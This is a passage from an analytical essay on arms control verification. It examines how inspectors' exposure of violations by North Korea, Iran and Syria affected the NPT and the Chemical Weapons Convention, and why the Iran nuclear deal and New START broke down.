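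The government first declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plants' operating records, measure the material, take samples, and leave cameras and seals to monitor the plants between visits. If the government's information is inadequate, the International Atomic Energy Agency can request a special inspection of other places. Disputes go to the agency's 35-country board of governors. If the board finds a country in non-compliance, the agency's statute requires it to tell the UN Security Council.

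Until 1991 inspectors mostly confirmed that declared material was where it should be. After that year's Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a research centre they had been visiting regularly. The agency then began to test whether declarations were complete as well as accurate, and North Korea's was among the first.

### North Korea's plutonium

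North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years after the treaty's deadline. It sent the IAEA its declaration on 4 May, and inspections began that month. According to the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste.

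The make-up of plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match each other and the reactor's history. By July 1992 the agency could see that they did not. Chemists can also date a separation, because one form of plutonium decays at a known rate into americium, which the separation process removes. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, and the agency could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

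North Korea gave an innocent explanation in a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated. It suggested that the agency had miscalculated, and said that in 1975 its scientists had poured solution from an early experiment into the waste tank. The experiment might explain why the waste did not match the plutonium, but not why the plutonium did not match the fuel it supposedly came from.

Old waste could have settled the question, because it would have held traces of everything North Korea had separated. According to a United Nations account, the United States gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures of the kind that usually store nuclear waste. The North Koreans had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. Inspectors briefly visited one site in September 1992 and saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information suggested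 that it had a hidden level below ground.

North Korea refused a second visit. It said that the sites were military and that the agency had no right to use information from a third country. The agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant. American satellites and treaty inspectors both contributed to the exposure, since the satellites could find the buildings but only the inspectors' samples could show that the declaration was false.

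On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never before demanded one from an unwilling government. On 25 February the board called access "essential and urgent" and gave North Korea a month to grant it. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT. The demand for access prompted this notice, since the board did not formally find North Korea in non-compliance until 1 April.

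North Korea gave other reasons for leaving. The United States and South Korea had just resumed Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise they had cancelled the year before. North Korea declared a "state of semi war" and said it would stay out until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the agency became impartial again. The exercise may have affected the timing, but North Korea had stayed in the treaty through years of Team Spirit exercises, whereas the approaching inspection was new in early 1993.

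### The Agreed Framework and the exit in 2003

The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. On 11 June 1993, after talks with American officials, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Western governments held that it was still a member. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea claimed a "unique NPT status" that it said excused it from ordinary inspections. The IAEA told its members that it had carried out no inspections in the country since September 1993 and that its monitoring of even the declared plants had deteriorated.

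In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and helped restart negotiations, which led to the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant under the agency's supervision and to remain in the NPT. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors by about 2003 and for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

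The Agreed Framework let North Korea put off accounting for its undeclared plutonium until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear parts were due to arrive. So the main response to the exposure was a bargain that kept North Korea in the treaty but left the violation unresolved. The bargain had some value, since inspectors lived near the existing reactor for eight years and confirmed that it was not running. But the construction project fell far behind, and workers did not pour concrete for the first new reactor until August 2002.

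In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied making any such admission. American intelligence agencies later became less confident about how far the programme had gone by 2002. The basic accusation still looks right, because in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges.

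The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day remained of the notice period it had suspended in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

| Step | 1992–93 | 2002–03 |
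|---|---|---|
| Violation | Undeclared plutonium, refused access | Secret work on uranium enrichment |
| Detection | Inspectors' samples, helped by American satellites | American intelligence |
| Disclosure | The IAEA reports to its board | The United States makes its accusation public |
| Response | Demand for a special inspection | Oil shipments stop |
| Result | Withdrawal notice, suspended after three months | Exit |

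Inspections exposed the violation that led to North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal, but not the one that led to its exit. Safeguards at the time covered only declared plants, so inspectors could hardly have found a hidden centrifuge workshop. Other events between the two crises probably influenced the exit more than the old inspection samples did. In January 2002 President George W. Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", and a year later American forces were gathering to invade Iraq, which he had also named.

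The strong claim still has better support here than in any earlier case. North Korea spent more than six years in the NPT without serious inspections and gave no sign of leaving. Once inspections began, it gave notice of withdrawal within a year. Without inspectors, it might have remained a member for much longer while building weapons, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. It would presumably have had to leave or be exposed when it wanted to test a bomb. Verification may therefore have shortened North Korea's membership by some years, but membership would have restrained the country very little in that time.

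### The findings against Iran

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water project at Arak. IAEA inspectors visited in 2003, wiped dust from surfaces, and found in it particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations. The agency concluded that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years.

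The board delayed a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which had agreed to broader inspections. After Iran restarted a uranium plant, the board found it in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, and in February 2006 it voted to report the case to the Security Council. Iran responded by ending the broader inspections but kept the basic ones its safeguards agreement required. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The sanctions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025.

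The second finding came on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out the grounds. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The agency concluded that three sites had belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018, then moved it to a location unknown to the agency. The board also accused Iran of cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived and of giving inaccurate explanations.

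The agency had again received outside help. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named the Turquzabad site months before inspectors took samples there. A government that distrusted Israel could dismiss his accusation more easily than the agency's laboratory results. Inspectors may contribute most to exposing violations by turning intelligence tips into evidence that many governments will accept. The United States had no international inspectors to test its case against the 9M729.

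Even so, only 19 of the board's 35 members voted for the finding. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, 11 abstained and two did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW. Iran answered the same day by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its Fordow plant. Inspectors planned to visit the new site, near Isfahan, on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

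### The attacks and the loss of access

There is little evidence that the finding led to the bombing, although the bombing came after it. Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, seven months before the vote. Israel was also mainly worried about Iran's enrichment, which Iran carried out largely in the open, whereas the finding dealt with old traces at old sites. The finding probably made the attack easier to defend diplomatically, and Iranian officials accused the agency of paving the way for it. Israel, one of the two attackers, does not belong to the NPT, the treaty that Iran had broken.

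Inspections did contribute to the attack in another way, though not by exposing a violation. The agency reported how much uranium Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, which is roughly 90 per cent. Before the bombing, it estimated the amount at 440.9 kilograms, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The NPT does not limit enrichment for peaceful purposes, but the figure still alarmed governments. Without inspectors, they would have had only estimates from intelligence agencies.

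In late June 2025 Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran blamed the agency for failing to condemn the attacks and cited safety concerns (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). By November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, according to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). He and Iran had agreed on a process for returning to the bombed ones. The agency's board then passed a resolution demanding information about the enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement in response (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

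On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, and the new war damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the talks that were to follow have produced no final agreement.

| Period | Inspectors' access in Iran |
|---|---|
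| Before 13 June 2025 | Declared enrichment plants and uranium stocks |
| November 2025 | Many undamaged sites, none of the bombed ones |
| June to early September 2026 | No declared facility |
| Quarter before the November 2026 board meeting | Bushehr nuclear power plant only |

The IAEA has not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025. It believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. It does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material.

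The board was slow to take its remaining legal step, which was to report Iran to the Security Council. It put this off in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the council, voted against. The four governments said their patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. That is true, but two rounds of bombing in the same period make it hard to tell what patience alone would have achieved.

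Iran and its accusers disagree about why the inspectors lost access. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He had earlier called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The IAEA replies that no technical reason now keeps its inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

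Iran has the stronger argument that the bombing caused the initial loss of access, because it was admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants until then, despite repeated criticism from the board since 2020. But the attacks do not excuse the earlier failures on which the 2025 finding rests, or explain everything that followed. In 2006 and again in November 2025, Iran reduced cooperation in direct response to votes by the board. Exposure therefore weakened verification at least twice without an attack immediately beforehand.

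### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has talked for years about leaving the NPT but has not given notice. In September 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The next day Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that members of parliament had introduced a withdrawal bill.

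On 23 November the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran remained a member and had not decided whether to leave, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). Rezaei had said that Iran might leave if the attacks resumed. The same day, the head of parliament's security committee said parliament could pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports. These officials tied the decision to war and to the United States, and none of them named the inspection agency's findings as the condition for leaving.

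Iran has several reasons to stay in the NPT. Leaving would suggest that it had decided to build a bomb, which could bring on another attack and embarrass Russia and China, which defend it at the IAEA and the UN. A threat to leave is also useful in negotiations only until Iran carries it out. Iran can already keep inspectors away from the places that matter most, so leaving would gain it little extra secrecy. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that no country can suspend such an agreement on its own, but in practice Iran has suspended most of its agreement for almost a year and a half.

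### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons and has 193 members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, watches members destroy the weapons they declare and makes routine visits to chemical factories. Members can demand challenge inspections almost anywhere on one another's territory, but none did so over Syria.

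Exposure of a chemical attack brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN inspectors already in the country confirmed the use of sarin, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the convention that October and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the last of them away by June 2014.

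Chemical attacks in Syria resumed before all its declared weapons had been removed. In April 2014 helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the convention bans as a weapon. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which could determine whether an attack had involved chemicals but not who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the attackers.

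In 2016 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one with mustard gas. Russia questioned the evidence but agreed that November to renew the mechanism for a year. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Without waiting for the investigators, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack had come. On 26 October the mechanism reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack.

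Russia vetoed a renewal two days before that report appeared, and vetoed two more attempts on 16 and 17 November, when the body's mandate ran out. It complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples whose handling they could not fully trace. These were real weaknesses, though the area was dangerous and held by rebels. The timing suggests that Russia mainly wanted to protect its ally, since it had accepted the body when the findings were less damaging. This is the clearest case so far of exposure destroying something, though it ended the investigating body, after 27 months, rather than the treaty.

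The convention's members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks near Ltamenah in March 2017, another at Saraqib in February 2018 and one that killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018. Russia could not block this team because no country has a veto in the OPCW, whereas the Joint Investigative Mechanism had depended on the Security Council for its mandate.

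In April 2021 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that no member had faced that penalty before, and Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic. The vote came eight years after Syria joined. President Bashar al-Assad continued to deny every attack, and Syria remained a member. Leaving would have weakened his denials and deprived Russia of its best argument for him, that Syria had given up its weapons.

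The OPCW had said for years that it could not consider Syria's declaration complete. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at sites that Assad's government had never declared. On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). It also approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons at a site north of Damascus.

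Syria corrected its violation because rebels overthrew the government, and the inspectors' findings probably had little to do with that. But the convention's survival made the correction easier. Syria was still a member, so the new government inherited the duty to declare and destroy the weapons, and an inspectorate with eleven years of files on the country was ready to help. If the other members had abandoned the convention in 2017, someone would have had to negotiate new obligations and inspections from the beginning.

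### What counts as an ending

| | North Korea | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | NPT | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Formal findings | 1993, 2003 | 2005, 2025 | 2016 to 2023 |
| Main response of the violator or its ally | Left | Restricted inspectors | Russia closed the investigating body |
| Violator's position in December 2026 | Outside | Member | Member with full rights |
| Treaty in December 2026 | In force | In force | In force |

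No compliant member left either treaty. Japan and South Korea had the strongest reason to leave, because North Korea's weapons threaten them directly, and both could probably build their own. They stayed, partly because the United States promises to defend them. Abandoning a treaty with so many members would not have punished the violator, and it would have released everyone else from a ban that the compliant members wanted to keep.

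Inspections give a violator an added reason to leave a treaty. The Soviet Union faced no inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas North Korea faced a demand to open two particular buildings. But of the six countries the IAEA's board has found in non-compliance since 1991 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), only North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Romania's new government had itself reported its communist predecessor's violations, and Libya gave up its weapons programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Syria's case concerned a suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that countries found in non-compliance do not usually leave.

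How often inspected treaties end after violations are exposed depends on what "end" means. For practical purposes, a treaty with many members has ended when it no longer restrains the countries whose restraint persuaded the others to join. By that test, Open Skies largely ended when Russia left, while the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT continue. The NPT is still in force and has lost only one of about 190 members, but calling it a complete success would be misleading, because the country that most worries its members admits inspectors to only one power plant.

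What happened to the violator and the inspectors should be recorded separately from what happened to the treaty. North Korea's withdrawal removed one member. Iran has suspended verification since June 2025 but remains in the treaty. The Joint Investigative Mechanism closed, but the convention had never depended on it. Counting these events as treaty failures would greatly overstate the damage exposure did, and leaving them out would hide most of that damage.

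North Korea's exit from the NPT has no agreed date. The treaty does not mention suspending a withdrawal, so many lawyers think that North Korea had to give a fresh three months' notice in 2003 and could not have left before April. Others doubt that its notice was valid. The members have never settled the matter, and at a meeting in 2003 the chairman avoided a dispute by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself. January 2003 is the most sensible date for a dataset, because North Korea has acted as a non-member since then.

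## The Iran nuclear deal and New START

Exposed cheating explains little about how the Iran nuclear deal or New START broke down. Both agreements had unusually intrusive checks and fairly short lives, so their dates alone would make them look like good evidence for the strong claim. The United States left the 2015 Iran deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported for more than two years that Iran was keeping to its limits. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, reached its agreed end date in February 2026 after almost six years without an inspection.

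### What Iran accepted

Iran reached the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. It was an unsigned political commitment with no exit clause or notice period, though the UN Security Council endorsed it. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted limits that would end at different times.

| Iran's commitment | Duration |
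|---|---|
| Enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Do no enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant | 15 years |
| Let inspectors monitor the making of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Let inspectors monitor uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

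American officials estimated that under the deal's limits Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before.

Inspectors could visit Natanz every day, and their instruments continuously measured enrichment. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets the IAEA seek access to undeclared sites. If Iran refused access, the dispute went to a commission of the seven countries in the deal and the European Union. Five of the eight members could order access, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it. The procedure could take no more than 24 days.

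### The heavy-water overruns

The IAEA reported its measurements every quarter but did not formally judge compliance. Its director general repeatedly said that Iran was carrying out its commitments. The only limit Iran exceeded in this period was on heavy water, which matters because the reactors that use it produce substantial amounts of plutonium, as the Associated Press' *UN report notes minor Iranian violation of nuclear deal* (2016) explains. The deal put Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required it to offer any excess for export.

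In February 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water exceeded the 130-tonne limit by about 0.9 tonnes for roughly a week. On 8 November inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes, less than 0.1% over the limit (IAEA, 2016). Nine days later, in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors*, Amano (2016) told the board that this was the second overrun and that Iran was already preparing to send some heavy water abroad. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) followed up on the plan, which involved 5 tonnes.

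Inspectors had detected and disclosed a breach within days, and Iran corrected it. In October 2017, President Trump listed the overruns among Iran's violations in a speech attacking the deal. His administration had already certified to Congress twice that Iran was complying. That month he refused to certify the deal again, arguing mainly that Iran had received too much sanctions relief for what it gave up.

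### The American exit

When Trump announced the US exit from the Iran deal on 8 May 2018, he criticized its terms. He argued that Iran could soon be close to a bomb even if it complied fully, that the limits would end too early, that inspectors had no unqualified right to visit military sites, and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

He also cited the nuclear archive that Israel had stolen from Tehran, calling it proof that Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear power. The archive was a kind of exposure, but it mainly described weapons work from before 2004. The IAEA had reported in December 2015, before the deal took effect, that Iran had run an organised effort of this sort. The governments that made the deal already believed Iran had once sought a bomb, which was why they wanted limits.

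A change of government explains the exit better. Trump had campaigned against the deal in 2016, and some of his first senior advisers persuaded him to stay in it. In March and April 2018 he replaced two of them with Mike Pompeo and John Bolton, who both opposed the deal, and he withdrew from it within weeks. Britain, France and Germany had the same inspection reports and stayed in the deal.

Critics of the deal were right that a clean record at declared plants did not prove Iran had nothing hidden elsewhere, since no inspector found the secret store at Turquzabad while the United States was in the deal. But Israel named the site four months after the United States left, so the discovery cannot have caused the American exit.

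### Iran's breaches and the return of sanctions

Iran kept to the limits for another year while the United States restored its sanctions, then broke the limits in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February, and enriched to 60 per cent in April. Iran announced most of these steps itself and said that the deal allowed them as a response to the American withdrawal.

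Any member of the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto favoured the accuser, whereas Russia had used it to protect Syria. The United States tried to trigger the procedure in 2020, but most of the council said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

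On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran, and the sanctions returned a month later. At the time, Iran held more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. The three governments had tolerated large breaches for six years, and they acted in August because their right to restore the sanctions would lapse on 18 October. They had offered to postpone that deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran, Russia and China call the restored sanctions void.

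A proven breach of substantive limits ended what was left of the Iran nuclear deal in 2025. But Iran committed the breach openly, after the United States had already left, and the deal's built-in deadline determined when the Europeans acted. The breach therefore doesn't fit the strong claim, which is about inspectors exposing hidden violations.

### How New START worked

New START's text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years.

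Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and submarines fairly well, but they don't normally show how many warheads a missile carries. Under New START, each side therefore gave the other a full database twice a year, reported changes in between, and could make 18 inspections a year. In the most important kind of inspection, as under START, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. They could check up to ten missiles a year this way, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which was a small sample but enough to make a false declaration risky.

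The parties to New START had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in an international law journal. Inspections had stopped in March 2020, so both sides must have used almost their full quotas for nine years. The United States found Russia in compliance every year up to the treaty's extension in 2021, and inspections continued throughout the INF dispute.

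New START nearly expired in 2021, as originally scheduled. Trump had offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Joe Biden took office on 20 January and agreed to the full five-year extension two weeks later. The change of government saved the treaty, though an earlier one had helped to end the Iran deal.

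### The quarrel over inspections

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause, and in August it gave notice of an inspection. Russia immediately exempted all its sites, citing a clause that allows temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. It said Western sanctions had made inspections one-sided. Normal flights to the United States had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to Russian planes, and countries along the route had tightened their visa rules.

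The United States answered that Russian inspectors had valid visas and usable air routes, and could take commercial flights. It read the exemption clause as covering specific problems at specific sites, and Russia had not named any. The American reading seems stronger, since exempting every site at once amounts to suspending inspections. Russia may have had real trouble with travel, but a government that wanted inspections to resume would have discussed the routes. Instead, Russia called off a November meeting of the treaty's commission four days before it was due to start, blaming the state of relations with the United States.

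In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in non-compliance with New START for the first time, because Russia had refused inspections and failed to reschedule a postponed meeting. The United States raised only a concern about warheads and judged that Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

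President Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START on 21 February 2023. He said that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine and get into Russian nuclear sites, and he wanted French and British weapons taken into account. Moscow called American requests for inspections cynical because Ukraine had attacked bases covered by the treaty, with Western help by Russia's account. Those attacks began in December 2022, four months after Russia had closed the bases to inspectors, so they do not explain the closure. A country at war might still reasonably worry about admitting its enemy's main supporter to its bomber bases.

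Russia also accused the United States of a substantive breach. According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), Russia complained that Washington had removed 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers from the count without converting them in a way that Russia could confirm. The United States replied that it had displayed the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it. Russia had made this complaint for years and still extended the treaty in 2021, so the complaint is unlikely to have been the main reason for the suspension. Bugos quotes the arms control analyst Andrey Baklitskiy as saying that New START "is suspended because relations are bad".

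### The warhead limit without inspectors

Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits and keep announcing its missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement also required. It stopped sending data and other notifications. The United States said it would also keep to the limits. In March 2023 it began withholding its own data, though it published its overall totals in May. In June it also began withholding most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It called these measures reversible and lawful responses to Russia's violations.

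Neither side could then properly check the other's warheads. Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, had listed 1,549, against a limit of 1,550. The U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024 but thought it might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The department said that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. Russia repeated its promise in December 2024 but declined to discuss the American concerns.

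The department's doubt about the warheads came from national technical means, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspections and data exchanges would have reduced the uncertainty, though the department says they would not have removed it all. The lack of verification thus produced a suspicion that nobody could confirm or dismiss. The department's five formal findings for 2024 all concerned verification duties (inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and the exchange of missile test data) rather than the number of weapons.

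### The expiry and what followed

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not include restoring verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and its text allowed no second extension.

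The American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament the next day that Washington would not have wanted an extension even if one had been legal. He gave most weight to China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, neither of which the treaty covered, but he also mentioned "serial Russian violations". Another official, Christopher Yeaw, made the same main objection, according to RFE/RL. He divided American, Russian and Chinese weapons into long-range and shorter-range forces and said the treaty covered only two of the six groups.

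Some members of Congress put more weight on Russia's conduct. In a January letter to the secretary of state, Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that New START no longer advanced arms control, citing Russia's violations and its halt to inspections. The dispute over inspections therefore probably weakened support for a successor treaty. It seems unlikely to have been decisive, since the complaints about China would have remained even if Russia had admitted every inspector.

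No binding agreement has replaced New START. Russian diplomats said in Geneva that neither country had any legal or political obligations left under it, though Foreign Minister Lavrov promised days later that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called an informal extension "hard to imagine", according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 Peskov was still saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

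On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no timetable or steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, but it is unclear whether the omission is significant.

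### Separating the causes

The useful test for each event is whether it would probably have happened if nobody had exposed a breach of the agreement's limits.

| Event | Had anyone exposed a substantive breach? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| US leaves the Iran deal, 2018 | Only two tiny overruns, both corrected | Change of government, dislike of the terms |
| Iran exceeds the limits, from 2019 | No | American exit and sanctions |
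| UN sanctions on Iran return, 2025 | Yes, mostly announced by Iran | Iran's breaches, with a deadline approaching |
| Russia blocks inspections, 2022 | No | War in Ukraine, quarrel over access |
| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | Only a disputed charge against the US | War in Ukraine |
| New START expires, 2026 | No, only a suspicion about warheads | Planned end date, American wish to include China |

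Only the return of UN sanctions clearly depended on violations, because the Europeans would have had no case for it without Iran's breaches. New START ended in 2026, three years after findings of non-compliance, so on paper it resembles the INF Treaty. But *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) had already named 2021 and 2026 as the treaty's two possible end dates when it was still running fairly smoothly.

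A planned end date does not fully explain why a treaty ends. Governments that value an expiring treaty can negotiate another one, as Russia and the United States did after START expired in 2009. New START's limits lapsed in February 2026 because the treaty reached its end date, but no replacement was ready because of the war in Ukraine and the American interest in China. Trump left the Iran deal long before its end dates arrived, and those dates were one of his main reasons for leaving.

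### Inspections as something to withhold

Verification may also have harmed both agreements by giving the parties inspections to refuse, which an unverified treaty would not have done. A government that wants to protest can exceed a treaty's limits or leave the treaty, but refusing inspectors is less drastic and easier to reverse. Russia refused inspections in 2022 to protest against American support for Ukraine, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. Iran used the same tactic in 2021, when it ended the extra inspections while seeking relief from American sanctions.

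Analysts with quite different politics saw Russia's conduct as a way to seek leverage. The Heritage Foundation's *The Russians Aren’t Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* warned that threatening the treaty's collapse could give the Kremlin influence over American and NATO decisions. Heather Williams, an arms control specialist quoted by Bugos, thought Russia had probably tried and failed to use New START to make Washington end its support for Ukraine. Withholding access also invites retaliation. Each refusal was itself a breach, and the refusals led to a formal finding of noncompliance, then to countermeasures, until both governments had stopped sending most of the data.

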